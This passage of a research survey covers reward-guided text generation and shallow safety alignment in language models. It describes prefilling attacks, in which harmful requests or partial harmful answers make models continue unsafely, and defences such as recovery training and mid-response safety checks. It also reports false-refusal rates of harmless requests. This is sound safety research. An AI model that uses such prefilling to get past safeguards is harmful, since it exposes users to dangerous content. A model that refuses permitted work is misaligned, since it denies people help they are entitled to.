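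An inherited label is often wrong about a particular pair of prefixes, but training on enough of these labels still gives meaningful scores. Rashid and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that a response continuing the first prefix beats a response continuing the second. This result also requires that one score per prefix can reproduce all these odds, which isn't always possible.

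A prefix score of this kind measures how often the prefix's continuations win, regardless of the margin. In the two-opening example, with comparisons drawn from the base model's own responses, a response that begins with A beats one that begins with B about 75% of the time. The prefix-trained model therefore scores A higher by 1.08. Sampling the opening with these scores and the ending with the true reward gives an average reward of 6.83, slightly above the 6.60 from expected values and far below the 9.78 of the whole-response target.

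Rashid and colleagues also prove that PARGS samples from a ratio of two different policies. For each length $i$, define a target over prefixes of that length,

$$\pi_i(s) \propto \pi_0(s)\,e^{r(x,s)/\beta},$$

which treats each prefix as if it were a finished response. PARGS then draws the next token with probability proportional to $\pi_{i+1}(sa)/\pi_i(s)$. In a single consistent policy, the probability of a prefix equals the total probability of its one-token extensions. Here that would mean $\pi_i(s)=\sum_a \pi_{i+1}(sa)$, which holds only if $e^{r(x,s)/\beta}$ is proportional to the average of $e^{r(x,sa)/\beta}$ over the base model's next tokens. The soft value has exactly this property. Scores that measure how often continuations win generally don't, so each length has its own target and the targets do not fit together. Rashid and colleagues accept this as the price of a method that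 runs in reasonable time.

The evidence on whether prefix training helps is mixed. PARGS had at least as high an average reward as ARGS in all of Rashid and colleagues' experiments. In English–German translation with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, ARGS lowered the BLEU score from 31.7 to 29.4 and greedy decoding with PARGS's prefix-trained model raised it to 33.2, but the standard errors are about 3.5.

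Xie and colleagues found the opposite. When they trained a reward model only on prefixes with inherited labels and used it in ARGS with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the average reward on HH fell from 2.51 to 2.37. The share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as unguided ones fell from 56.3% to 46.0%. One response, a recipe for scrambled eggs, ended in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." They attribute the decline to the inherited labels. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human judges, agreed with these labels on fewer than 45% of pairs of five-token prefixes. This suggests that the training signal is noisy at the start of a response, though it doesn't prove the labels wrong, because a judge who sees only the opening may also fail to foresee how the response will turn out.

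The paper's method, SP-PRM, keeps a prefix pair only if a second reward model, trained on whole responses, agrees with the inherited label, and it gives more weight to pairs on which that model is confident. This brought the average reward to 2.60 and the GPT-4 figure to 57.0%, slightly above plain ARGS, but the gain in reward is smaller than the reported uncertainty. Agreement with the whole-response preference rose to about 65% at 50 tokens but was still only a little above 55% at 5 tokens, so the method helped least with the earliest choices. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the filter relies on a whole-response model to judge prefixes, and it is doubtful that such a model can judge them reliably.

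On grade-school mathematics problems, ARGS lowered the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 54.0% to 45.5%, and SP-PRM brought it back only to 52.5%. The 3-billion-parameter version fell from 61.5% to 55.0% with ARGS and reached 61.0% with SP-PRM. Best-of-N with 16 responses and the original reward model reached 63.5% for the smaller Llama and 70.5% for the larger one, so that reward model was useful when it scored only finished solutions.

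Xie and colleagues also measured safety, using harmful requests with the words "Sure here's" appended to elicit compliance. The smaller model produced the harmful output in 58.4% of cases without guidance, 52.1% with ARGS and 50.3% with ARGS and SP-PRM. Best-of-N with 64 responses lowered the rate to 41.4% with the original reward model and 38.2% with SP-PRM.

### Learning the expected value from the base model

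Controlled Decoding avoids inherited labels by learning from the base model's own continuations. Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train the prefix scorer. One, called CD-FUDGE after an earlier method, trains the scorer to predict a base-model response's final reward from each of its prefixes. Many responses share similar prefixes but end with different rewards. Predicting the average of those rewards minimizes the squared error, so the scorer learns the expected reward.

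The other, CD-Q, uses the fact that the expected value of a prefix equals the average expected value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It trains the scorer to satisfy this equation at every unfinished prefix and to match the reward at the end of the response. CD-Q can learn from any stored collection of responses, but needs the base model's probabilities during training.

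Both methods give the scorer a well-defined target. They also make the scores for stopping and continuing comparable, because the score of a prefix estimates the score of a finished response. Guidance then depends heavily on the quality of that estimate. Both versions of token-by-token guidance achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO or DPO when the reward was response length, but they improved little on the baselines when the reward came from HH preferences. Using the same scorers to choose among blocks of text helped substantially, but still did not match best-of-N.

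The HH scorers were weak even on complete responses. They picked the preferred response in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noisy training data. A scorer that loses this much accuracy on complete responses is unlikely to detect the smaller differences between single tokens.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies a similar idea to the reward model itself. It proposes training the model so that its output at each token equals the expected final reward given the text so far. The change in output at each new token then measures how much the token raised or lowered the expected reward, without a second network. In offline training, the expectation is an average over continuations in the training data. A prefix that people in the dataset usually continued well can therefore get a high score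 even if the base model would continue it badly.

### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to both kinds of average. Their counterexample to Controlled Decoding has one opening that leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another that always leads to 4. The expected values are 0 and 4, so the scorer rates the second opening higher, although the best response begins with the first. Prefix training fails similarly if the dataset pairs the best response's opening mostly with bad endings.

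Their method, FaRMA, aims for the best-completion value instead. Since the best completion of a prefix is also the best completion of one of its extensions, this value satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a V(sa).$$

Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete pairs and the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on prefixes of preferred responses. An ordinary reward model would need a separate run for every token in the vocabulary to find the maximum, so FaRMA outputs the scores of all possible next tokens at once. This also makes generation much faster, because FaRMA needs one reward-model call per token, while ARGS with ten candidates needs ten. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, no prefix scores higher than a prefix of the best response.

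The soft value, which solves the usual objective exactly, depends on the base model. Their other argument, that a value function should not depend on the model one is trying to improve, therefore doesn't hold for that objective. The expected value also depends on the base model, but its flaw is that it ignores the guidance that will be applied to later tokens.

The best-completion value rests on the opposite assumption, that later steps will find the best ending. They do in the two-opening example, where the values are 10 for B and 6 for A, so sampling at temperature 1 picks B 98% of the time. When the true reward steers the ending, the average reward is 9.91 and the KL divergence is 2.18, both slightly higher than the whole-response target's 9.78 and 2.03.

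Suppose that the response worth 10 has a probability of one in a million after B, rather than one in five, and that B otherwise leads to 2. The best-completion values do not change, so the procedure still picks B 98% of the time. But steering the ending at temperature 1 raises the chance of finding the good response only to 0.3%, and the average reward drops to 2.09, compared with 3.5 without guidance. The soft value of B falls from 8.39 to 2.00, below A's 5.43, so the whole-response target favors A again and averages 5.64. If the procedure is limited to the ten most likely tokens, it may never reach the response worth 10.

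The outcome depends on how the improbability is spread across tokens. If the one-in-a-million ending consists of twenty successive choices, each with a probability of one half, then best-completion guidance favours the right token by about 3,000 to 1 at every step and finds the ending 99% of the time. The reward is then close to 10, but the KL divergence from the base model is about 14, so at temperature 1 the KL penalty is larger than the entire reward. Best-completion scoring suits someone who wants the highest reward and can keep steering to the end, but it doesn't approximate the whole-response target when good endings are rare.

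The maximum is also difficult to learn because it is taken over the whole vocabulary, while most prefixes in a preference dataset occur with only one or two next tokens. Nearly all the scores being compared are therefore extrapolations, and taking the maximum favors overestimates. The original problem of undetermined scores can thus recur one token later. FaRMA's guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes unlimited data.

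### How the methods compare

The table gives average rewards from Rashid and colleagues' 2024 and 2025 experiments. TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The rewards come from a separate whole-response reward model and are comparable only within a column.

| Method | TL;DR, GPT2-large (2024) | HH, Llama-2-7B (2024) | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B (2024) | TL;DR, Llama-3.2-1B (2025) | HH, Pythia-2.8B (2025) |
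|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| PARGS (prefix training) | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA (best completion) | – | – | – | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – | 2.05 | 1.92 |

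Each figure is an average over 50 or 100 responses, usually with a standard error of around 0.2, so many of the gaps are within the noise. On HH in 2024, for example, PARGS had a statistically significant advantage only over unguided sampling. ARGS beat unguided sampling in every column, which is more informative. Although its prefix scores are undetermined in theory, a whole-response reward model usually helps somewhat in practice, at least with dialogue and summaries. Its failure on mathematics suggests that it does not help with tasks where one wrong step spoils the result.

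Best-of-10 scored far higher than every stepwise method on HH and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to best-of-10 for only 36% and 29% of those prompts, with ties on another 11% and 19%. On TL;DR summaries, PARGS came out slightly ahead. Best-of-10 also uses more computation, adding nine times the base model's, whereas PARGS adds 4.3 times with GPT2-large and 0.47 times with Llama-2-7B, whose reward model is about twenty times smaller. With the same computation as PARGS, best-of-n could therefore sample fewer than ten responses, particularly with Llama-2-7B.

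FaRMA matched PPO and DPO to within the margin of error and generated the test summaries in 5 minutes, compared with 32 for ARGS. In 2025, Rashid and colleagues used CARDS instead of best-of-N because earlier work had found it better and less computationally demanding. CARDS resamples segments of text until their reward passes a threshold. With DPO's average reward as the threshold, CARDS averaged a reward of 1.73 on TL;DR in 17 minutes. A higher threshold raised the average to 2.60, well above FaRMA, but took 78 minutes, so FaRMA's advantage is mainly speed. The results also provide little evidence on whether the best-completion value is the right target, because FaRMA differs from the other methods in architecture and training too, and no experiment changes only the target.

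### Suppressed end-of-response tokens

Guidance that acts on every token also acts on the one that ends the response. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Its guide is a general-purpose language model with strong safety training rather than a reward model. Gan, Li and Luo blended the guide's next-token probabilities with those of base models specialised in mathematics, code or medicine, giving the guide more weight when the base model was less confident. Such guidance is meant to restore safety that specialisation has weakened. Specialisation had weakened it in the mathematics and code models but not in the medical one.

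The clearest results are for Mathstral-7B on grade-school mathematics problems. The second column gives the share of outputs that continued past an end-of-response token. An answer is "buried" if the correct number appears in the output but is not the last number, which is the only one the evaluation checks.

| Guide | Ran past the end | Buried answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.5% | 79.0% |
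| Ministral-8B | 23.7% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 16.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |

With Qwen3 as the guide, accuracy fell by more than 50 points, although the reasoning was almost intact. Counting the buried answers as correct raises accuracy to 89.0%, compared with 90.5% without guidance. In these buried cases, the model solved the problem but kept writing and ended with a different number. Scoring the first answer would hide most of the drop, but users would still get responses that continue past the solution.

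Running past the end was not always so harmful. Llama and Gemma suppressed the end-of-response token as often as Qwen3 but lowered accuracy by only about three points, so the harm depends largely on what the guide adds afterwards. Suppression also varied by subject. Qwen3 caused none in code or medicine, whereas Llama suppressed the token in 64.6% of code outputs and 28.4% of medical ones. Gan and colleagues conclude that one cannot pick a safe guide without testing it on each base model. Guides from the same family as the base model, as with Ministral and Mathstral, caused comparatively little suppression in all three subjects.

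These figures do not carry over directly to reward models, which do not generate text and so have no writing style to pass on. But a reward model trained on whole responses has the scale problem described above, in which an arbitrary constant can make stopping more or less likely. Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of prefix scorer affects response length. ARGS, PARGS, Controlled Decoding and FaRMA all call the base model once per token, so the number of calls shows how long their responses are. In Rashid and colleagues' 2025 experiments on HH, their responses averaged 72, 77, 63 and 90 tokens respectively, with the same base model and preference data.

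## Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

Safety training changes the weights of an existing model (the base model) so that it refuses harmful requests without reward guidance, prefix scores or search. Like reward-guided generation, it can make the rest of a response depend on its opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment, because the training changes the model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens.

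### What a refusal phrase does to an untrained model

Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B alongside the chat versions that Meta and Google had trained to be safe. They used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge whether each response was harmful. The chat models refused with stock phrases. Llama's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

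The researchers then placed such a phrase at the start of responses from base models, which had no safety training, and let the models continue from there.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

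Without a supplied opening, the chat versions gave harmful responses to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, so a five-word opening made the base models about as safe as the chat versions. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a sentence that begins this way usually continues as a refusal. The exact wording matters, presumably because an apology can still lead into an answer. The judge looked only for harm, so a response that refused and then rambled also counted as safe.

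This experiment shows that changing the opening would be enough. To find out whether real safety training takes that route, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer $h$ to each of the 330 requests and compared the chat model with the base model at every position $k$:

$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big).$$

Both models receive the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $D_k$ measures how much their predictions for the next token differ. For both model pairs, $D_k$ was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Partway through a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions are nearly the same as the base model's. Such chat models are therefore much less safe once a response has begun with something other than a refusal.

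Some decline in $D_k$ would occur anyway, because grammar and context leave fewer options in the middle of a sentence, so any two competent models will agree more there. A fine-tuning experiment gives firmer evidence. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat version on a harmless task, summarising conversations, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that shrinks the update for a token as its probability rises above the original chat model's, applying this restraint much more strongly to the first five tokens than to the rest. The harmful rate rose only to 3.2%, while the summaries scored 50.1 instead of 51.7. Gemma's chat version lost almost none of its safety on this task even without the restraint, so the restraint could make little difference there.

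### Why training never teaches recovery

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate responses written by people. Nobody naturally writes a response that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses halfway through, so the training data contain no such examples. Reinforcement learning scores responses the model writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training cannot penalise a harmful continuation or reward a recovery.

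The exact solution to the KL-regularised objective still includes recovery. Suppose the base model starts to comply with a harmful request 70% of the time and otherwise refuses. After starting to comply, it turns back to a refusal once in a thousand times. A refusal earns a reward of 0 and a harmful answer −10, and the temperature is 1. The table compares the base model, the best policy that changes only the opening, and the whole-response target.

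| | Base model | Only the opening changes | Whole-response target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting to comply | 70% | 0.01% | 0.24% |
| Chance of turning back afterwards | 0.1% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Harmful answers overall | 69.9% | 0.011% | 0.011% |
| Average reward minus KL cost | −6.99 | −1.204 | −1.202 |

The target recovers from a bad opening 96% of the time and the shallow policy almost never does, but they give equally few harmful answers overall. Their objective values differ by 0.002, compared with a total improvement of about 5.8 over the base model. Training estimates the objective from a limited number of noisy samples, so it has practically no chance of detecting that difference. An evaluation that lets the model write its own openings wouldn't detect it either.

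Lock-in thus has different causes in guided decoding and safety training. In guided decoding, an inaccurate prefix score selects a bad opening, and the procedure cannot replace it. A safety-trained model usually opens correctly but is weak on prefixes that training rarely reached. A more accurate prefix scorer would therefore not change a shallowly trained model, and a model trained to recover from bad openings could still produce a poor response if guided by a bad scorer.

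### Small gradients for predictable tokens

Training on a whole refusal, which may be hundreds of tokens long, mainly changes the start of the model's response. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a response in the way it began. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the rest, so training on the later tokens changes little.

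Their argument starts from the softmax, which converts the network's raw output $z_i$ for each token into a probability $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivatives of all the probabilities with respect to all the raw outputs form the matrix

$$A=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so squaring the matrix can't increase its trace. Now assume that, after some position, the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Then

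$$\|A\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}(A^2)\le \mathrm{tr}(A)=1-\sum_i p_i^2\le 1-(1-\epsilon)^2<2\epsilon.$$

If the raw outputs change with the weights at a rate of at most $C$, the probabilities change at a rate of at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, that is less than 5% of $C$. The later tokens then contribute very little to the gradient, so the update acts mostly on the opening. After the update, the later tokens are still almost as predictable, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. Lyu and colleagues prove this for supervised fine-tuning and for DPO, provided that the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so the theorem covers only a limited total amount of training.

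The assumption of near-certainty is the weak point. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assign to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful responses. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, as expected, but levelled off around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues consider this high, because ordinary language offers many ways of saying the same thing, and treat it as support for a softer version of the assumption. But with $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound on $\|A\|_F^2$ is 1, which every softmax satisfies.

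In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of a token's loss with respect to the raw outputs has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. If that probability averages 0.5, the average length is between 0.5 and 0.71, compared with 1 to 1.41 for a token to which the base model gave almost no probability. So the later tokens may have gradients about half as large, and there are many more of them. On these figures, predictability can make training favour the opening tokens, but it can't stop the model from learning from the later ones.

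Larger gradients on the later tokens would not necessarily help. In supervised fine-tuning, they would teach the model how to continue a refusal but not how to break off a harmful answer. In DPO, each preference pair can include a harmful response, so the model does train on text that follows a bad opening. The gradient argument therefore matters more for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning.

DPO's formula also favours early tokens. It multiplies the updates at all positions by a common factor, $1-\sigma(\beta k)$, where $k$ is the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the refusal and the harmful response. The factor starts at 0.5. Suppose training raises the refusal's first token from 5% to 99% and lowers the harmful response's first token from 30% to one in a million. This alone makes $k$ about 15.6, and with $\beta=0.1$ the factor falls to 0.17. The change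 at the first position has then cut the updates at every later position by about two thirds. Preference pairs whose opening words already show which response is preferred would add to this effect.

### A rival account based on position

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also point to a weak gradient but attribute the weakness to position itself. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger signal because they depend on less context, while the signal for late tokens is diluted as it passes through attention over a long text. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. On this view, safety training is incomplete at late positions regardless of how predictable the text there is.

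For Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. The number of "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the trained model does, was 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones for harmful requests, and 30 and 25 for harmless ones. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. These counts are hard to interpret because each model's probabilities add up to one, so some tokens must be base-favoured wherever the models differ.

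These measurements describe the trained model and are consistent with either account of how training produced it. The argument about many loss terms also leaves unclear why the choice of the first token should change most, because the gradient that flows back from later tokens to earlier positions improves the prediction of the later tokens.

Their most striking result comes from decoding. At each step, they computed how much more the base model favoured each token than the trained model did, and subtracted a multiple of that difference from the token's score:

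$$z(a)=z_{\text{chat}}(a)-\alpha\,\big(z_0(a)-z_{\text{chat}}(a)\big).$$

This method has the same form as the token-by-token guidance described earlier, with the difference between the trained and base models as the reward. Among responses that already had a harmful opening, it lowered the share that continued harmfully from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general benchmark scores changed by less than two points. The trained model thus still differs from the base model in a useful direction at later positions, but too weakly to change what it writes.

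The two accounts lead to different predictions about text that is both late and surprising, such as a refusal after fifty tokens of a harmful answer. The base model gives that refusal a low probability, so training on it should change the model a lot if predictability weakens the gradient, but only a little if position does.

### Training on responses that recover

Qi and colleagues trained a chat model on text in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the examples built from these, the refusal came directly after the request, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The interrupted answers are incoherent, so neither human writers nor the model would normally produce them. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original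 responses and gave these 80% of the weight in the loss.

The table gives the share of harmful continuations for Llama's chat version when a response already begins with part of a harmful answer.

| Harmful tokens already written | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. So few examples had such a large effect tens of tokens into a response, which is evidence against the idea that late positions are inherently hard to train. The result is consistent with both the account based on predictability and the simpler explanation that the original training data contained no recoveries.

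Bach and colleagues developed a training method that penalises tokens favoured by the base model when they appear in harmful responses. On Llama 2, it reduced the rate of harmful continuations from 23.0% to 0.5%, about as well as recovery training, which reduced it to 0.8%. On Qwen 2.5, the method reduced the rate only from 85.9% to 44.3%.

Recovery training appears to work best at depths similar to those in its examples. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 on responses that already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the ordinary chat version. But it refused far less often than it did at shorter depths. Longer training examples could presumably extend the range, though they would need to cover each new depth.

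### Harmless requests refused at the first token

The first few tokens can also determine whether the model refuses a harmless request. A question about how to kill a computer process contains the word "kill", which also appears in dangerous requests. If the model begins with "I cannot", the most natural continuation is a reason for refusing.

The first token separates refusals from other responses well. In a demonstration for the dialogue toolkit *SDialog* (2025), the most likely first token was "I" for harmful requests, with an average probability of 0.95, and "Here" for harmless ones, with an average probability of 0.26. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama-2-7B-chat refused 50 harmful requests, every refusal started with "I" and 96% started with "I cannot fulfill".

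Gu and colleagues turned this into a defence by forcing the model to start every response with one of the tokens that begin its own refusals. They forced only one token because longer phrases constrained the model too much and lowered the quality of its responses. A helpful answer can still begin with "I", whereas "I cannot" leaves very little room for one.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *First Token Matters*. They made reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, begin with the phrase "Let's think about safety first." R1-8B and R1-7B in the table are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous.

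| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 37.3% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 22.4% |
| R1-7B | 49.2% → 24.6% | 13.2% → 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% → 0.3% | 1.6% → 6.0% |

The same few words made all three models safer and three to four times as likely to refuse a harmless request. Yang and colleagues also trained a single artificial token to replace the phrase. With R1-8B, the token did better than the phrase on both measures, with 2.2% unsafe answers and 11.6% false refusals. With R1-7B, it lowered unsafe answers to 4.8% but left false refusals at 37.2%.

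The start of a response may also be a poor place to decide whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues examined the internal states of Llama 3.1 during harmful and harmless conversations. Immediately after the request, the states for the two kinds of conversation overlapped. They became easier to separate as the response grew, if the researchers read the state at a suitable token. The harmful conversations included requests designed to look innocent, so plainly worded harmful requests may be separable sooner. Still, a model that commits at the first token does so without evidence that would be available a few sentences later.

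Changing the training data can reduce false refusals without making responses longer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on a stock statement of refusal, on the reason for refusing, and on both. In all four model families, models trained only on the reasons complied with far more harmless but harmful-looking requests than the other models did, while complying with few harmful ones. The other models still complied with fewer of these harmless requests when asked to think step by step before answering. This suggests that training on the stock statement itself makes models refuse too readily.

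In newer models, the opening of a response is a less reliable guide to whether the model refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares counting refusals by their opening phrase with judging the whole response. For GPT-5 mini, 32.8% of responses opened like a refusal but only 20.9% were refusals, so more than a third of those openings led to an answer. Claude Opus 5 often refuses conversationally, without a stock phrase, so only 7.0% of its responses opened like a refusal, but 11.5% were refusals.

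False refusals have also become rare on older tests. The models in that comparison refused at most 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Some false refusals come from a separate filter and so don't depend on the model's first token. On one difficult set of harmless requests to Opus 5, a filter blocked 17.4% and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

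### How far the finding holds for reasoning models

A reasoning model can open with a neutral word before it refuses or complies. Yang and colleagues found that R1-8B and R1-7B began most responses to harmful requests with "Okay" or "Alright", including many that ended in a refusal. The original finding, that a stock opening marks a refusal and determines the rest of the response, does not hold for these models.

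But their first token still has a strong influence. Replacing it with a single safety-related word lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 37.4% to 4.5% for R1-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% for R1-7B. Phrases of up to eight tokens did not consistently improve on this.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. From the ordinary chat versions of Llama and Qwen, they extracted directions in the internal states that are associated with refusing, then measured how far the reasoning models' states pointed the same way. The reasoning models partly resembled the chat models while processing a harmful request, but at the first generated token their refusal signal dropped sharply, while the chat models' signal stayed high. The drop was about nine times larger for the Llama pair than for the smaller Qwen pair. Yang and colleagues link the drop to the reasoning models' habit of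 starting with an agreeable word.

These are small models that learned to reason by imitation, so they may not represent the strongest systems. Zhang and colleagues also tested some larger ones. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss refused almost all direct harmful requests, but it refused less than 10% of the time once a response contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. Both models date from 2025, so refusals still depended on what was already written in at least that generation. It is harder to establish whether the newest closed models are shallow in the original sense, because the per-token comparison requires the base model's probabilities, which their developers don't release.

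### Judging the response again while writing it

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, reuses a model's existing safety training. In a chat model, every response follows a short marker that opens the assistant's turn. During safety training, refusals always came directly after this marker, so the model learned to assess harm there. The method inserts the marker again in the middle of a response, which prompts the model to reassess everything written so far.

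In the simpler version, the procedure pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and adds the marker to a copy of the unfinished response. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If they contain a refusal, the procedure stops the original response and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and resumes the original. This version requires no training. It restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text, but was less effective for models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model.

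The second version feeds the marker to the model and applies a linear classifier to the resulting internal state, without generating extra text. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on about 600,000 internal states from harmful and harmless conversations, and it was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out data. It stopped nearly all harmful responses at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, including those of the DeepSeek model. That model's internal states therefore differed between harmful and harmless text, even though it kept writing harmful text. The classifier raised almost no false alarms on ordinary tasks, whereas asking Gemma 2 outright whether its response was harmful increased refusals on XSTest from 14.0% to 20.6%.

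These checks stop a bad response but do not repair it. A user who reads the text as it appears may also see everything written before the check.

### Deciding before answering

If the start of a response has so much influence, a model could use it to think about the request. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to write three things in a fixed order: an assessment of what the user intends, a decision to comply or refuse, and the reply. The researchers knew in advance which of the multi-turn training conversations were harmful, so the reward was simply 1 if the model's decision in the final turn was correct and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise.

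Across five multi-turn tests, the average share of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking for the same format without training raised the averages only to 66.3% and 71.8%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

False refusals on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On a harder set, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. A model that refuses more than half of such harmless requests would be frustrating to use, though Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest.

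Most of the protection came from the decision line. Removing it lowered safety on every test, and on conversations written by human testers, safety fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment lowered safety much less but increased false refusals, so the assessment seems to help the model apply its decision to the right requests.

Ma and colleagues also adapted the refusal-phrase experiment by setting the model's decision themselves. When they set it to "refuse", even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. When they set it to "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained ones stayed far safer, so training had changed the replies as well as the decisions. The trained model still commits early, but it examines the request first. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the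 decision and then faded.

### Optimising every position at once

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, avoid committing to an opening at all. Their method, SEA, is a form of reward guidance that revises all the tokens of a response together. It represents the response by the raw outputs $y$ for every position, which can change gradually, whereas words can only be swapped. Starting from a response by the base model, it repeats the update

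$$y \leftarrow y+\eta\,\nabla_y\Big(\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)+\text{noise},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient shows how to change each position so that the whole response becomes more probable under the base model and earns a higher reward. The noise makes the procedure sample from the whole-response target instead of climbing to the nearest peak. After 10 to 50 updates, SEA converts the result back into text. The reward model's view of the ending can thus change the first word, which no left-to-right procedure allows without going back.

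The table shows the share of harmful responses to 520 harmful requests. All the methods used the same reward model.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 66.0% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 43.9% | 28.3% | 8.9% |
| ARGS | 26.0% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| SEA | 5.6% | 6.9% | 3.9% |

In one example that Yuan and colleagues analysed, the KL divergence from the initial response was about 5 at most positions and nearly 8 towards the end, so it was not concentrated at the start. With the 8B model, SEA took 9.2 seconds per response, compared with 7.3 for best-of-64 and 63.3 for ARGS. SEA used about 70% more memory than best-of-64 because it computes gradients through both the base model and the reward model.

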